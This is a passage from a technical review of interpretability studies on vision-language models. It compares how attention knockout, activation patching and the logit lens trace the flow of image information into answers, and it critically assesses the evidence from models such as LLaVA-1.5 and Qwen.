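How far the replacement can extend also depends on how much a model gains from the image. LLaVA-NeXT-7B normally answers only 57.6% of one set of questions about spatial relations correctly. For this set, Chowdhury and colleagues' procedure cut computation by almost 90% while aiming to lose no more than 3% of accuracy. Although accuracy was already low, it fell to 51.1% on the full test set, a relative loss of 11%. Chowdhury and colleagues had chosen the layers using 100 validation questions, too few to detect a 3% loss reliably. The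 evidence for the sensitive band is more convincing than the evidence for the exact number of layers a model can do without.

### An object's tokens keep its information

If the visual tokens change little at first, information about an object should stay at the object's position. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in LLaVA-1.5 by replacing selected visual tokens at the backbone's input with an average visual token. They asked questions such as "What is on the bed?" and started the model's answer with "It is a" so that the next token would name the object.

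Replacing an object's own tokens, about 13 on average, turned 33% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Also replacing the tokens directly around the object, about 33 in total, raised this to 87%, so the neighbouring tokens matter too. Replacing 40 random tokens changed no answers, and replacing the 40 that a gradient-based method rated most important changed 50%.

Neo and colleagues also tested "register tokens", background tokens with unusually large vectors that may summarise the whole image. Replacing them changed only 3% of the answers, but images had an average of three such tokens each. A similar test by Schaumlöffel and colleagues also pointed to the object's own tokens.

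The direction of these results is clear, but the samples may be small. Neo and colleagues report a dataset of 4,318 images for two further tests, in which LLaVA-1.5 described the image or said whether an object was present. But all the percentages they report for these tests are multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests the results come from about 40 images.

To follow the visual tokens through the layers, Neo and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate state to find the word that state most resembles. For each of 170 photographs with large objects, they picked the layer where the most object tokens matched the object's name. On average, 23.7% of the object tokens matched at that layer, and the average layer was 25.7 of 33 (counting the input as a layer). In Qwen2-VL-2B, the averages were 6.5% and layer 25.1 of 29.

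Visual tokens look most like words in layers where replacing their computation often has little effect on the answer. If a token decodes to "cow" in layer 26, the information is present there, but the model may have used it ten layers earlier, in a less word-like form.

### The question's tokens take up the image

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used attention knockout to trace how information moves from the image to the question to the answer. They took six types of questions, averaging 920 questions each, from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Three types offer two options, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The others ask for a comparison, a yes or no, or an attribute such as an object's position. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly.

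They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the answer's probability, $(p_2 - p_1)/p_1$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities before and after blocking. Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, and three other LLaVA models gave similar results.

Blocking attention from the question's tokens to the image lowered the probability at two depths. The drop averaged about 60% around layers 0 to 4. Around layer 10, it was about 21% for four question types and smaller for comparisons and yes-or-no questions. Each layer number is the middle of the blocked window, so a window at layer 4 extends to layer 8.

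Zhang and colleagues then blocked the patches showing the objects in the question separately from all other patches. The other patches accounted for most of the early drop, and the objects' patches for most of the later one. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the image and then the details needed for the answer. The first part of this conclusion is less certain, because the other patches usually far outnumber the objects' patches, and blocking more patches should cause a larger drop. The difference in number can't explain the later result, around layer 10, where blocking the smaller group had the larger effect.

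The early drop is also hard to reconcile with the LLaVA-7B results of Palacios and colleagues, who blocked the text from the image for six layers and lost less than 10% of the image's benefit. The two measures can differ because a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.36 is a 60% loss, yet "brown" remains the answer if no other word exceeds 0.36. Model size may also matter, since Zhang and colleagues found less early transfer from the other patches in the 7B version. Early transfer may therefore strengthen the answer in LLaVA-1.5-13B without being essential for it.

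The two stages don't seem to be a general feature of these models either. In *FG-TRACER*, Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to three models and found the two stages only in LLaVA-1.5-13B. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image information moved into the text in a single stage in the middle layers. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B also had a single stage, which began at its first cross-attention layers.

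### The last token collects the answer

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the question's tokens influenced the last token most in the middle layers. Blocking this connection lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30% for questions that offer a choice of two attributes, and by less for other types. Blocking the connection from the image to the last token had a negligible effect for most types and a slight effect for questions that ask for an attribute without offering options. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the image reaches the answer mainly through the question.

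They applied the logit lens to the last token and found that the probability of the correct answer rose from almost zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers. The answer first appeared in lower case, as in "wood", and the capitalised "Wood" replaced it in later layers. Late layers thus still change the form of an answer that the model already has. Palacios and colleagues found much the same in LLaVA-7B, where a simple classifier applied to the last token's state at about layer 14 identified the correct option nearly as accurately as the full model did.

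Neo and colleagues also blocked the last token from attending to the image, but got a different result. They tested LLaVA-1.5 on their 100 questions about objects, blocking this attention in about ten layers at a time. The table shows the remaining performance, where 1.00 means no loss.

| Blocked from the last token | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
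| Object tokens and their direct neighbours | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All other visual tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The last token appears to take information directly from the object's tokens, mostly in layers 15 to 24. A sliding-window test on LLaVA-Phi-3 showed the same pattern. Neo and colleagues also tested Basu and colleagues' suggestion that the model first gathers image information in the last row of visual tokens. Blocking that row from attending to the rest of the image did not change the results for these questions.

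Blocking the object and its neighbours in every layer still left two thirds of the performance, so information about the object must also reach the answer in other ways. Neo and colleagues didn't block the question's tokens, so their results don't show how much of this information passes through those tokens. The two studies, which used different questions and measures, disagree on how much information the last token gets directly from the image.

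The earlier *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) also blocked the image from the question, the generated answer or both. It found the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2 critical for visual information.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, studied the last token with causal tracing instead. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat 500 COCO photographs, asked whether each one contained an object that was in fact there, and recorded the probability of "yes". For the corrupted runs, they added Gaussian noise to the entire image. They then restored an attention output, an MLP output or a full hidden state in one of the 32 layers, for one of seven groups of tokens, including the object's visual tokens, the word for the object and the last token.

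The last token's attention outputs had a strong effect in the middle layers. That token's attention to the object's visual tokens and to the word for the object also rose sharply around layer 15. MLP outputs mattered first at the object's visual tokens, then at the word for the object, and finally, in the deeper layers, at the last token.

Full hidden states mattered at the visual tokens in layers 0 to 10 and at the last token in layers 18 to 31. Some shift of this kind has to occur in any LLaVA-type model, so the informative finding is that it happens around layer 14. The attention result doesn't settle the dispute about the two pathways, because the last token's attention output mixes information from the image with information from the question.

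All of Li and colleagues' tracing questions have the answer "yes", so a component that makes the model more inclined to say "yes" would also score well. They partly checked for this when they applied their results. They took the last token's attention and MLP outputs from the three highest-scoring layers and added them to as many as ten later layers. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 78.96% to 85.17% on the adversarial part of POPE, which asks about both present objects and plausible but absent ones. Accuracy was 78.46% when they used only the first ten layers and 80.42% when they used only the last ten.

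A greater tendency to say "yes" would be unlikely to raise accuracy on such questions, so the middle layers probably carry information about the object. Weighting by the exact restoration scores contributed little, since accuracy was still 84.42% when Li and colleagues left it out.

### Captions and step-by-step answers

Most of these experiments measure a single answer token. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the tokens' probabilities, and it collapses easily. If knockout lowers each probability by 5%, the probability of a 125-token answer falls by 99.8%. Saporita and colleagues therefore take the $L$-th root before comparing the probability $\hat p$ after knockout with the original probability $p$:

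$$\Delta = \frac{\hat p^{\,1/L} - p^{\,1/L}}{p^{\,1/L}} \cdot 100$$

In the example, $\Delta$ is −5%, whatever the length. But averaging can hide a large effect on a single word. If the probability of "brown" falls by 90% in a 20-token caption and nothing else changes, $\Delta$ is only about −11%.

Saporita and colleagues applied this measure to captions of COCO photographs, questions about written text in images (TextVQA) and step-by-step answers about charts (ChartQA). For captions and written text, all three models continued to use information directly from the image after the question tokens already contained image information. Qwen2.5-VL did so more strongly in its final layers on every task. A caption has to mention many things that "Describe the image" does not name, so it makes sense that the model would keep using the image while generating one.

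For charts, the models used the image while writing out their reasoning. When Saporita and colleagues supplied the finished reasoning and looked only at the final answer, Llama and Qwen used almost nothing from the image, while LLaVA still used some. Llama and Qwen had already copied what they needed from the chart into text, so a trace of the final answer alone would wrongly suggest that they ignore the chart.

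Saporita and colleagues also ranked frequent words by how much their probability fell when the text could not attend to the image. In LLaVA's captions, the probability fell by 81.8% for "that", 55.4% for "near", 10.0% for "a" and 1.3% for "food". In answers about charts, it fell by 66.2% for "first". They conclude that words for relations and steps in reasoning depend strongly on the image, while grammatical words do not.

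"Near" fits this conclusion, but "that" and "first" convey little about a picture. These words often come where a sentence could continue in several ways, so any disturbance might change the model's wording. "Food", by contrast, tends to follow "a plate of", where few other words are likely. Repeating the test with an equally strong disturbance that leaves the image information intact would show how much of the ranking reflects the image.

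### Components behind false "yes" answers

The studies by Zhang, Neo and Saporita and their colleagues traced correct answers. Liu, Zhong and colleagues also traced wrong ones, using 1,000 questions about absent objects from the adversarial part of POPE. In each of the five models they studied, they found 26 to 48 attention and MLP layers whose effect differed clearly between correct and wrong answers.

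Components with a larger effect on correct answers were mostly in the middle and later layers, which is consistent with where other studies found information about the answer reaching the last token. Components with a larger effect on wrong answers were more common in the early layers and near both ends of the network. The exact layers differed considerably between models, even between two versions of InternVL3.

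Many of these components have overlapping effects. Restoring a whole group together produced, on average, only 32% of the sum of the effects of restoring each member separately. A map of single components can therefore exaggerate how much each one contributes.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues then reduced the output of the components linked to wrong answers. This lowered the rate of false "yes" answers by 40% to 76% and reduced accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Reducing the output of the same number of random components gave no such benefit, and switching off the components linked to correct answers reduced accuracy to chance.

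The smallest reduction, in LLaVA-NeXT, was from 5.0% to 3.0% on a test set of 400 questions, a difference of eight answers at most. Accuracy alone can't rule out a general shift toward "no", because a drop in false "yes" answers can offset a rise in false "no" answers. The intervention carried over to questions about relations in three of the five models, but mostly not to questions about attributes such as color.

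### How the depths compare

The table lists the layers where each study located the transfer of image information or the computation it depends on. The layer numbers are not fully comparable, because some are midpoints of windows and others are ranges.

| Study | Model | Method | Task | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Attention knockout | Six types of GQA questions | Image to question around layers 0–4 and 10; question to last token in the middle layers |
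| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Attention knockout | Naming an object | Object to last token mainly in layers 15–24 |
| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat | Corrupted-image patching | Whether an object is present | Last token's attention in the middle layers, with a sharp rise around layer 15 |
| Palacios and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, OneVision-4B, InternVL2-8B | Skipping layers for visual tokens | Six benchmarks | Largest losses around layers 8, 16 and 12 respectively |
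| Saporita and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Attention knockout | Captions, written text, charts | Image to text from the first layers in LLaVA and in the middle layers in Qwen |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Replacing activations with averages | Objects, spatial relations, science | Sensitive band at about layers 14–21 |
| Liu, Zhong and colleagues | Five models | Corrupted-image patching | Whether an object is absent | Components that support correct answers mostly in the middle and later layers |

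The middle layers of the backbone matter in every row, but the important layers start later in Qwen2.5-VL and OneVision. This suggests that the exact layers found in LLaVA-1.5 are a poor guide to those in newer models.

### The same task in text and in pictures

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model uses the same components for a task when the input is an image as when it is text, such as counting bananas in a photograph or in a list of words. They built image and text versions of five tasks: counting, arithmetic, the order of colored objects, factual recall and judging the mood of a scene. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

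For each task and form, they looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that is enough to do the task. They estimated the importance of every component with a gradient-based approximation to patching and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then replaced all other activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. A circuit qualified if it preserved more than 80% of the model's logit difference, measured against a model with every component replaced. On average, text circuits contained 7% of the components and image circuits contained 15%.

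On average, only 18% of the components were common to both forms, after correction for chance. Nikankin and colleagues split each circuit by position into the data (the picture or the list), the question and the last token. The overlap was close to zero for the data, 12% for the question and 38% for the last token.

They then swapped these parts between the two circuits. Swapping the question parts or the last-token parts hardly reduced performance, although the two circuits' versions shared few components. Swapping the data parts reduced it as much as using random components. A model therefore seems to handle the question and the answer similarly for both forms, and to differ mainly in how it processes the picture or the list. The low overlap may partly reflect redundancy of the kind that Liu, Zhong and colleagues found, since the selection can pick different components from a group that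 does the same job.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared each visual token with the tokens of the matching text, layer by layer. The two became more similar with depth, but mostly after later token positions had already taken in information from the image. To address this, they used a method called back-patching. They ran the model once, saved the visual tokens' states from a layer in its second half, and put them into a layer in the first half during a second run. The question's tokens could then use a more text-like representation of the image.

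Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap to text. The largest gain was 17.8 points, for Pixtral on judging mood. The other 14 results averaged a gain of about 3.7 points.

Nikankin and colleagues tried several hundred combinations of layers for each task and reported the best, which makes some improvement likely even if back-patching does nothing useful. As a control, they did the same with text prompts, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. But the models already did better on text, so they had less room to improve.

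Factual recall gained only 0.3 to 2.4 points. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that recognising a person or landmark may require better processing at the question's tokens, which back-patching the image does not provide.

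## Why patching and attention knockout give different answers

Neo and colleagues concluded that LLaVA-1.5 gets an object's identity directly from the visual tokens, while Zhang and colleagues concluded that image information reaches the answer through the question. Both groups used attention knockout, which tests whether a model can do well without a connection, but the model may still use that connection when it is available. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues applied knockout and two kinds of patching to the same questions, and the methods often identified different pathways.

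### Shapes and photographs

Salazar and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated the central experiments on InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used three tasks: identifying an object (recognition), locating it in the image (localization), and locating it relative to another object (relation). Each task has 400 simple drawings and a set of natural photographs. The drawings show a colored shape above, below, left or right of the center, and the relation drawings add a second shape in the center. "Where is the circle in the image?" and "Where is the circle in relation to the star?" therefore both depend on the circle's position.

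For patching, they paired each drawing with one that differs only in the shape or position the question asks about. They paired photographs with their mirror images for questions about left and right, and with photographs of different objects for recognition. This gave 61 pairs of photographs for recognition, 959 for relations and 1,770 for localization. The standard prompt asks for a single word and lists no options.

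The experiments patched the visual tokens, the question's tokens and the last token separately. They never patched or blocked the chat-format markers, such as those between the question and the model's reply, so some of the results have more than one possible interpretation.

### When the image and the question disagree

Suppose one photograph in a pair shows a dog and the other shows a cat. The researchers run the model on the dog photograph, but at every layer they replace the states of the question's tokens with those from a run on the cat photograph. The visual tokens still carry information about the dog, while the question's tokens carry whatever information they picked up about the cat. If the model answers "cat", the last token must have taken the answer from the question's tokens.

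Salazar and colleagues found that for relations, 98.0% of answers about drawings and 91.4% of answers about photographs followed the patched question. For recognition, the shares were 0% for drawings and 3.3% (two of 61 pairs) for photographs. For localization, they were 0% and 89.9%. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model may first have to find the object in the question when a photograph contains others. The relation drawings fit this explanation, because adding a second shape and naming it in the question was enough to change the pathway, even though the same position determines the answer. Adding unrelated shapes to the localization drawings would show whether extra objects alone change the pathway.

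Listing the possible answers in the prompt changed the pathway for recognition. With an instruction such as "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle", patching the question's tokens in the middle layers often changed the answer. The options probably give the model words to compare with the image, as in the multiple-choice questions used to trace BLIP. Tracing experiments often use such prompts, which can alter the recognition pathway that researchers are trying to find.

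For the other tasks, neither listing the options nor rewording the questions changed which pathway dominated. The 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL also gave the same result for each task. The largest deviation was in the 8B model, where 20.5% of the answers about relation drawings followed the image, compared with 2.0% in the 4B model.

Strictly, these results show which source determines the output when the image and the question conflict. Salazar and colleagues interpret them as showing which pathway the model normally uses. But if the last token normally took somewhat more of its evidence from the image than from the question, the image could determine the output in almost every conflict, and the results would not show the question's contribution.

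### Reading the curves layer by layer

Patching one layer at a time shows when the information moves. A high restoration score for the visual tokens at layer 10 means that some later layer still reads the answer from them. When the score falls, the remaining layers no longer depend on the visual tokens for the answer. If the information passes through the question's tokens before reaching the last token, their score rises as the visual tokens' score falls, then falls as the last token's score rises.

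The curves for relation questions show this whole sequence. For recognition, the curve for the question's tokens stays flat at zero. The last token's curve always ends at 1, so the informative difference is whether the question's curve rises first.

A small contribution could still produce a flat curve, because Salazar and colleagues calculated the score from probabilities. Suppose the model prefers "dog" by 7 logits for one photograph and "cat" by 7 logits for the other. If patching the question reduces the preference for "dog" from 7 to 3, the probability of "cat" rises to only about 5%, so the restoration score is 0.05. A score based on the logit difference would be 4/14, or 0.29.

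*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, by Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, compares the depth of this handover in seven models. They blurred photographs, darkened them or added noise, and selected multiple-choice questions that the models then got wrong. They restored clean states either at all visual tokens or at all tokens after the image. The second group includes the last token, so their text curve can't distinguish the direct pathway from the text-mediated one, but it does show the depth at which the visual tokens stop mattering.

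| Model | Layers in backbone | Text restoration rises above half | Image restoration falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 |

Image restoration falls below half at 31% of the backbone's depth in LLaVA-1.5 and at 55% in Gemma 4. The gap between the two depths in each row is the band of redundancy. The table's decimals come from interpolating between layers.

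Bhutani and colleagues also applied knockout to the same questions in three of the models, blocking the text from attending to the image from a given layer onward. In LLaVA-1.5, about half of the answers that depend on the image survived when the blocking began at layer 10.1, almost exactly where image restoration fell below half. The knockout and restoration layers were 12.9 and 14.1 in Qwen2-VL. In Gemma 4, they were 22.3 and 26.4 on one benchmark but 22.6 and 22.4 on another. Patching and knockout can therefore agree closely when both measure how long the text depends on the image.

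### Blocking a pathway the model uses

Salazar and colleagues instead used knockout to test whether a model needs a particular pathway. They blocked attention between two groups of tokens in every layer. Preventing the last token from attending to the image had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-4B. For recognition in photographs, accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points, although patching had indicated that the model takes the answer from the visual tokens. Preventing the question's tokens from attending to the image did more harm, lowering accuracy by 34.9 points for relations in photographs.

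Salazar and colleagues tested whether the question's tokens could supply the answer alone. They gave the model an image of random noise and replaced the states of the question's tokens at every layer with those from a run on the original image. The model recognised 100% of the shapes and 81.9% of the objects in photographs. The question's tokens therefore contained information about the object's identity in the ordinary run, even though the last token followed the image when the image and the question's tokens conflicted.

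Salazar and colleagues repeated this test with black images and with white images. Accuracy on recognition in photographs rose to 91.7% with both, so the noise had probably interfered with some answers. Accuracy on relations and localization stayed between 94.7% and 96.7% whether the images were noise, black or white.

On the localization drawings, the patched model had a restoration score of only 0.08 and ranked "center" as the most likely word for 399 of the 400 drawings. Its accuracy was still 100% because Salazar and colleagues compared only the four permitted answers, and the correct one always ranked highest among them. The intact model also ranked "center" first for 184 drawings, so its perfect accuracy depends on the same scoring rule.

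### What the model uses, what it needs and what would suffice

Each intervention tests a different property of a pathway. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, with drawings before the slash and photographs after it.

| Question | Measure | Recognition | Relations | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model use? | Answers that follow the patched question when the image disagrees (%) | 0 / 3.3 | 98.0 / 91.4 | 0 / 89.9 |
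| What does it need? | Change in accuracy when the last token can't attend to the image (points) | 0 / +1.4 | 0 / −1.5 | 0 / +3.6 |
| What does it need? | Change when the question can't attend to the image (points) | 0 / −2.7 | −10.5 / −34.9 | 0 / −18.3 |
| What does it need? | Change when the last token can't attend to the question (points) | 0 / +2.1 | 0 / −1.5 | 0 / −1.6 |
| What would suffice? | Accuracy with the question's tokens from the clean run and a noise image (%) | 100 / 81.9 | 100 / 94.9 | 100 / 95.8 |

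Salazar and colleagues describe the text-mediated pathway as a fallback to which the model reroutes. Blocking attention from the last token leaves the states of all earlier tokens unchanged, so the question's tokens don't start doing anything new, although this description suggests they do. Only the last token changes, because it attends more to the question and the other remaining tokens, as it would after any knockout. The fallback may be little more than this shift in attention.

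The knockout results for relations are harder to explain. Patching indicates that the answer reaches the last token from the question's tokens, yet blocking that connection reduced performance by at most 1.5 points. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the information may travel through the unblocked chat markers, or that the model may revert to the direct pathway.

The markers could also account for part of the apparent direct pathway in recognition. They come after the question, can attend to the image, and keep their original states when researchers patch the question, so a dog's identity could pass from the visual tokens to a marker and then to the last token. Blocking the last token from attending to either the image or the question would help test this. If accuracy stayed high, the answer would have to come through the markers.

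### How well this reconciles the earlier studies

Salazar et al. propose that Neo et al. and Zhang et al. reached different conclusions because they studied different tasks. Neo et al. tested recognition, while many of the questions in Zhang et al. offered options or required a comparison. The results of Salazar et al. support this explanation. They used the questions from Neo et al. to test recognition in photographs and found that offering options shifts recognition toward the text. The explanation also fits a result from Zhang et al., who saw slight use of the direct pathway when a question asked for an attribute without offering options.

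However, this is still an interpretation. Salazar and colleagues did not repeat the earlier experiments in full, and their main results come from Qwen3-VL, while both earlier studies used LLaVA-1.5.

The knockout results for LLaVA-1.5 fit the account less well. Patching again indicated a direct pathway for recognition, but when the question's tokens couldn't attend to the image, accuracy on the recognition drawings fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as the model's score without an image. Either the text-mediated pathway matters more in LLaVA than patching suggests, or blocking all 576 visual tokens disrupts the question's tokens so much that the last token can no longer use the image.

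Knockout results for the same connection also conflict directly. Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 kept only 67% of its performance when the last token couldn't attend to the object and its surroundings. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the entire image, the score on the recognition drawings fell by 0.5 points. If LLaVA can fall back on the question so easily, it should have done so in Neo and colleagues' experiment too. The two studies used different images and measures, and Salazar and colleagues do not report this knockout for LLaVA on the photographs, which would allow a fair comparison.

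Salazar and colleagues warn that corrupted images can trigger a fallback. Their warning also applies to Li and colleagues' experiments, which covered whole photographs with noise. The recognition results for Qwen3-VL show that this risk is real, because the question's tokens appeared to matter with a noise image but not with a second photograph.

The tasks are also less distinct than the account requires. Cui and colleagues asked the model for the color of the square to the left of the green one. Salazar and colleagues count this as recognition, although the model also has to work out a spatial relation.

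### Self-repair in text-only models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had already reported similar compensation in a text-only model with 7 billion parameters, tested on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for unrelated prompts. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. The researchers warn that a component can be important even if removing it does little damage.

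Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the removal of a head, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss.

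Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than from a backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so this division enlarges the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of the repair.

Because accuracy hardly fell, Salazar and colleagues infer that self-repair is stronger in vision-language models than in text-only models. But a model can still answer "dog" after the logit for "dog" has lost most of its lead over other answers. The incomplete repair found in text-only models could therefore also leave accuracy unchanged, so comparing the two kinds of model requires logits from both.

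Whether self-repair involves a backup that switches on is also in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are already active before anything is removed. In four text-only models, they identified one or two neurons that carry about half of the signal for judging a statement true or false. They then changed this signal in steps instead of deleting it, and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$:

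$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they carry the signal of the opposite statement. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the component responds to the signal, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the component's contribution that does not depend on the signal.

If a backup switches on, its response should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead found a reliable linear response in 68 of 81 components. In 52 of these the slope was negative, which means the component opposes the signal in normal use and opposes it less as the signal weakens. They selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so these proportions don't describe the models as a whole.

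Researchers could run the same test on the direct pathway by weakening the last token's attention to the image in steps and checking whether the influence of the question's tokens grows steadily or jumps. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) suggests another test, which measures how much repair a particular head provides in a text-only model. The test removes the main heads, repeats the removal with the suspected backup head held fixed, and compares performance. In a vision-language model, the suspected backups would be the heads through which the last token attends to the question.

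### Correct answers in the middle layers of wrong runs

The tests so far trace where a correct answer comes from. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Genpei Zhang (2026) studied wrong answers to POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Zhang applied the logit lens to the middle layers and found that the correct answer ranked first in at least one of them in 68% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model.

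Zhang then patched in middle-layer states from other questions that the model had answered correctly. This corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and at most one of 50 in InternVL3 at any single layer and position. He concludes that the answer encoded in the middle layers does not drive the final prediction. The only exception among single heads was head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3, which corrected 13 of 50 errors and 16 of 50 in a second sample.

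The design of the patching test makes its null result much less informative. To prevent the patch from imposing another question's answer, Zhang used only questions with the opposite correct answer. If the correct answer was "yes" but the model said "no", the patched states came from questions whose correct answer was "no". These states supported the model's existing mistake, so there was little reason to expect them to produce "yes".

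The middle layers may not have encoded the correct answer. When a model wrongly said "no", they favored "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases. When it wrongly said "yes", the correct answer, "no", appeared in fewer than 5%. We would expect this if the middle layers tended toward "yes" whatever the image showed. That tendency could also explain why adding LLaVA's middle-layer prediction to its final logits corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers in the main group but none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. Zhang acknowledges that applying one such correction to the whole benchmark does not raise accuracy.

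The exception in InternVL3 is also hard to interpret. Replacing the head's output with random values of the same size corrected 7 of 50 errors, and replacing it with zeros corrected 5, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the head. The extent of the search is unclear because Zhang reports 12,600 patched runs for Qwen, but the numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs he lists multiply to 100,800.

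Bhutani and colleagues provide better evidence that information can be readable without affecting the answer. In five models, simple classifiers and the logit lens could still read the answer at layers where restoring the visual tokens no longer affected the model's output.

### Longer answers and smaller components

Salazar and colleagues identified pathways only for a single answer token. They found the same pathways when they supplied the beginning of a longer answer, such as "The circle is located at the", but this still tests only the next word.

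In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) examined whole responses, mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In counting tasks where the model gave only a number, it no longer needed the image after processing the question. When it reasoned step by step, blocking the image during the response lowered accuracy. With synthetic scenes, blocking it after 32 generated tokens lowered accuracy about two thirds as much as blocking it near the start. Blocking it after 64 tokens lowered accuracy only slightly.

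This dependence varied with the information already available as text. A written list of the objects removed the loss in the counting tasks only if it included their colors. Osaka and colleagues also replaced the image's stored attention keys and values with those of another image partway through the response. This shifted the model's count toward the other image's, but less so after the model had written down the colors it needed. They caution that a knockout that causes no loss doesn't show that the image is unused, because other pathways may compensate and changes in individual answers may cancel out.

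Salazar and colleagues also patched whole groups of tokens, so their results don't identify which components carry the information. Visual tokens contribute very unequally. Bhutani and colleagues tested four models at this stage in the vision encoder, using a gradient-based ranking to choose which tokens to restore. Restoring only 12 to 23 tokens achieved half the effect of restoring all of them. Random selections needed roughly four to fifteen times as many tokens to achieve the same effect.

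Attention heads can be harder to isolate because their effects overlap. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* examined heads that promote an answer from prior knowledge over what the image shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 such heads together changed many answers, but in 85.5% of these cases, no single head's removal was enough to change the answer. The same was true of only 35.3% of cases in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Testing heads one at a time would therefore miss most of the mechanism in Qwen-VL, though it would find much of it in PaliGemma.

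## When the image contradicts stored knowledge

If a vision-language model is asked the color of a banana in a photograph and the banana is blue, the image supports "blue", but what the language backbone learned from text supports "yellow". If the model answers "yellow", the color information may not have reached the backbone in a usable form, which would be a failure of perception, or it may have reached the backbone but stored knowledge overrode it, which would be a failure of use. Both failures produce the same output, so researchers have looked for the difference in the model's activations.

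### The Visual CounterFact images

Much of this research uses Visual CounterFact, a dataset that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built for *Pixels Versus Priors*. They chose objects with a well-known color, found a photograph of each on a white background, and shifted the object's hue without changing its texture or shading. For size, they paired objects whose real sizes differ at least tenfold and resized them, so that a fly might appear larger than a strawberry. They report 575 image pairs for color and 877 for size. Later studies use fewer, such as 493 for color and 727 for size.

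LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B answered two kinds of questions about objects shown in ordinary and recolored images. "What color is this strawberry?" tests whether a model can read the image, and "What color are most strawberries?" tests its stored knowledge. On the first question, the models were right about 82 to 84% of the recolored images, at most 4.2 percentage points less than for ordinary images. Many of the errors were disagreements over shades, such as gold and orange. On the second question, accuracy fell from 84–87% with ordinary images to 38–47% with recolored ones. The models were therefore much more likely to say that most strawberries are blue after seeing a blue one than to call a blue strawberry red.

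Golovanevsky and colleagues also applied the logit lens to each layer and concluded that predictions start from stored knowledge and shift to the image in the middle to late layers. When they asked about "most" objects, which of the two colors ranked higher changed between layers in 58% of cases for LLaVA-NeXT, but in only 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro. The shift therefore doesn't describe the typical case well in Qwen2-VL or Janus-Pro.

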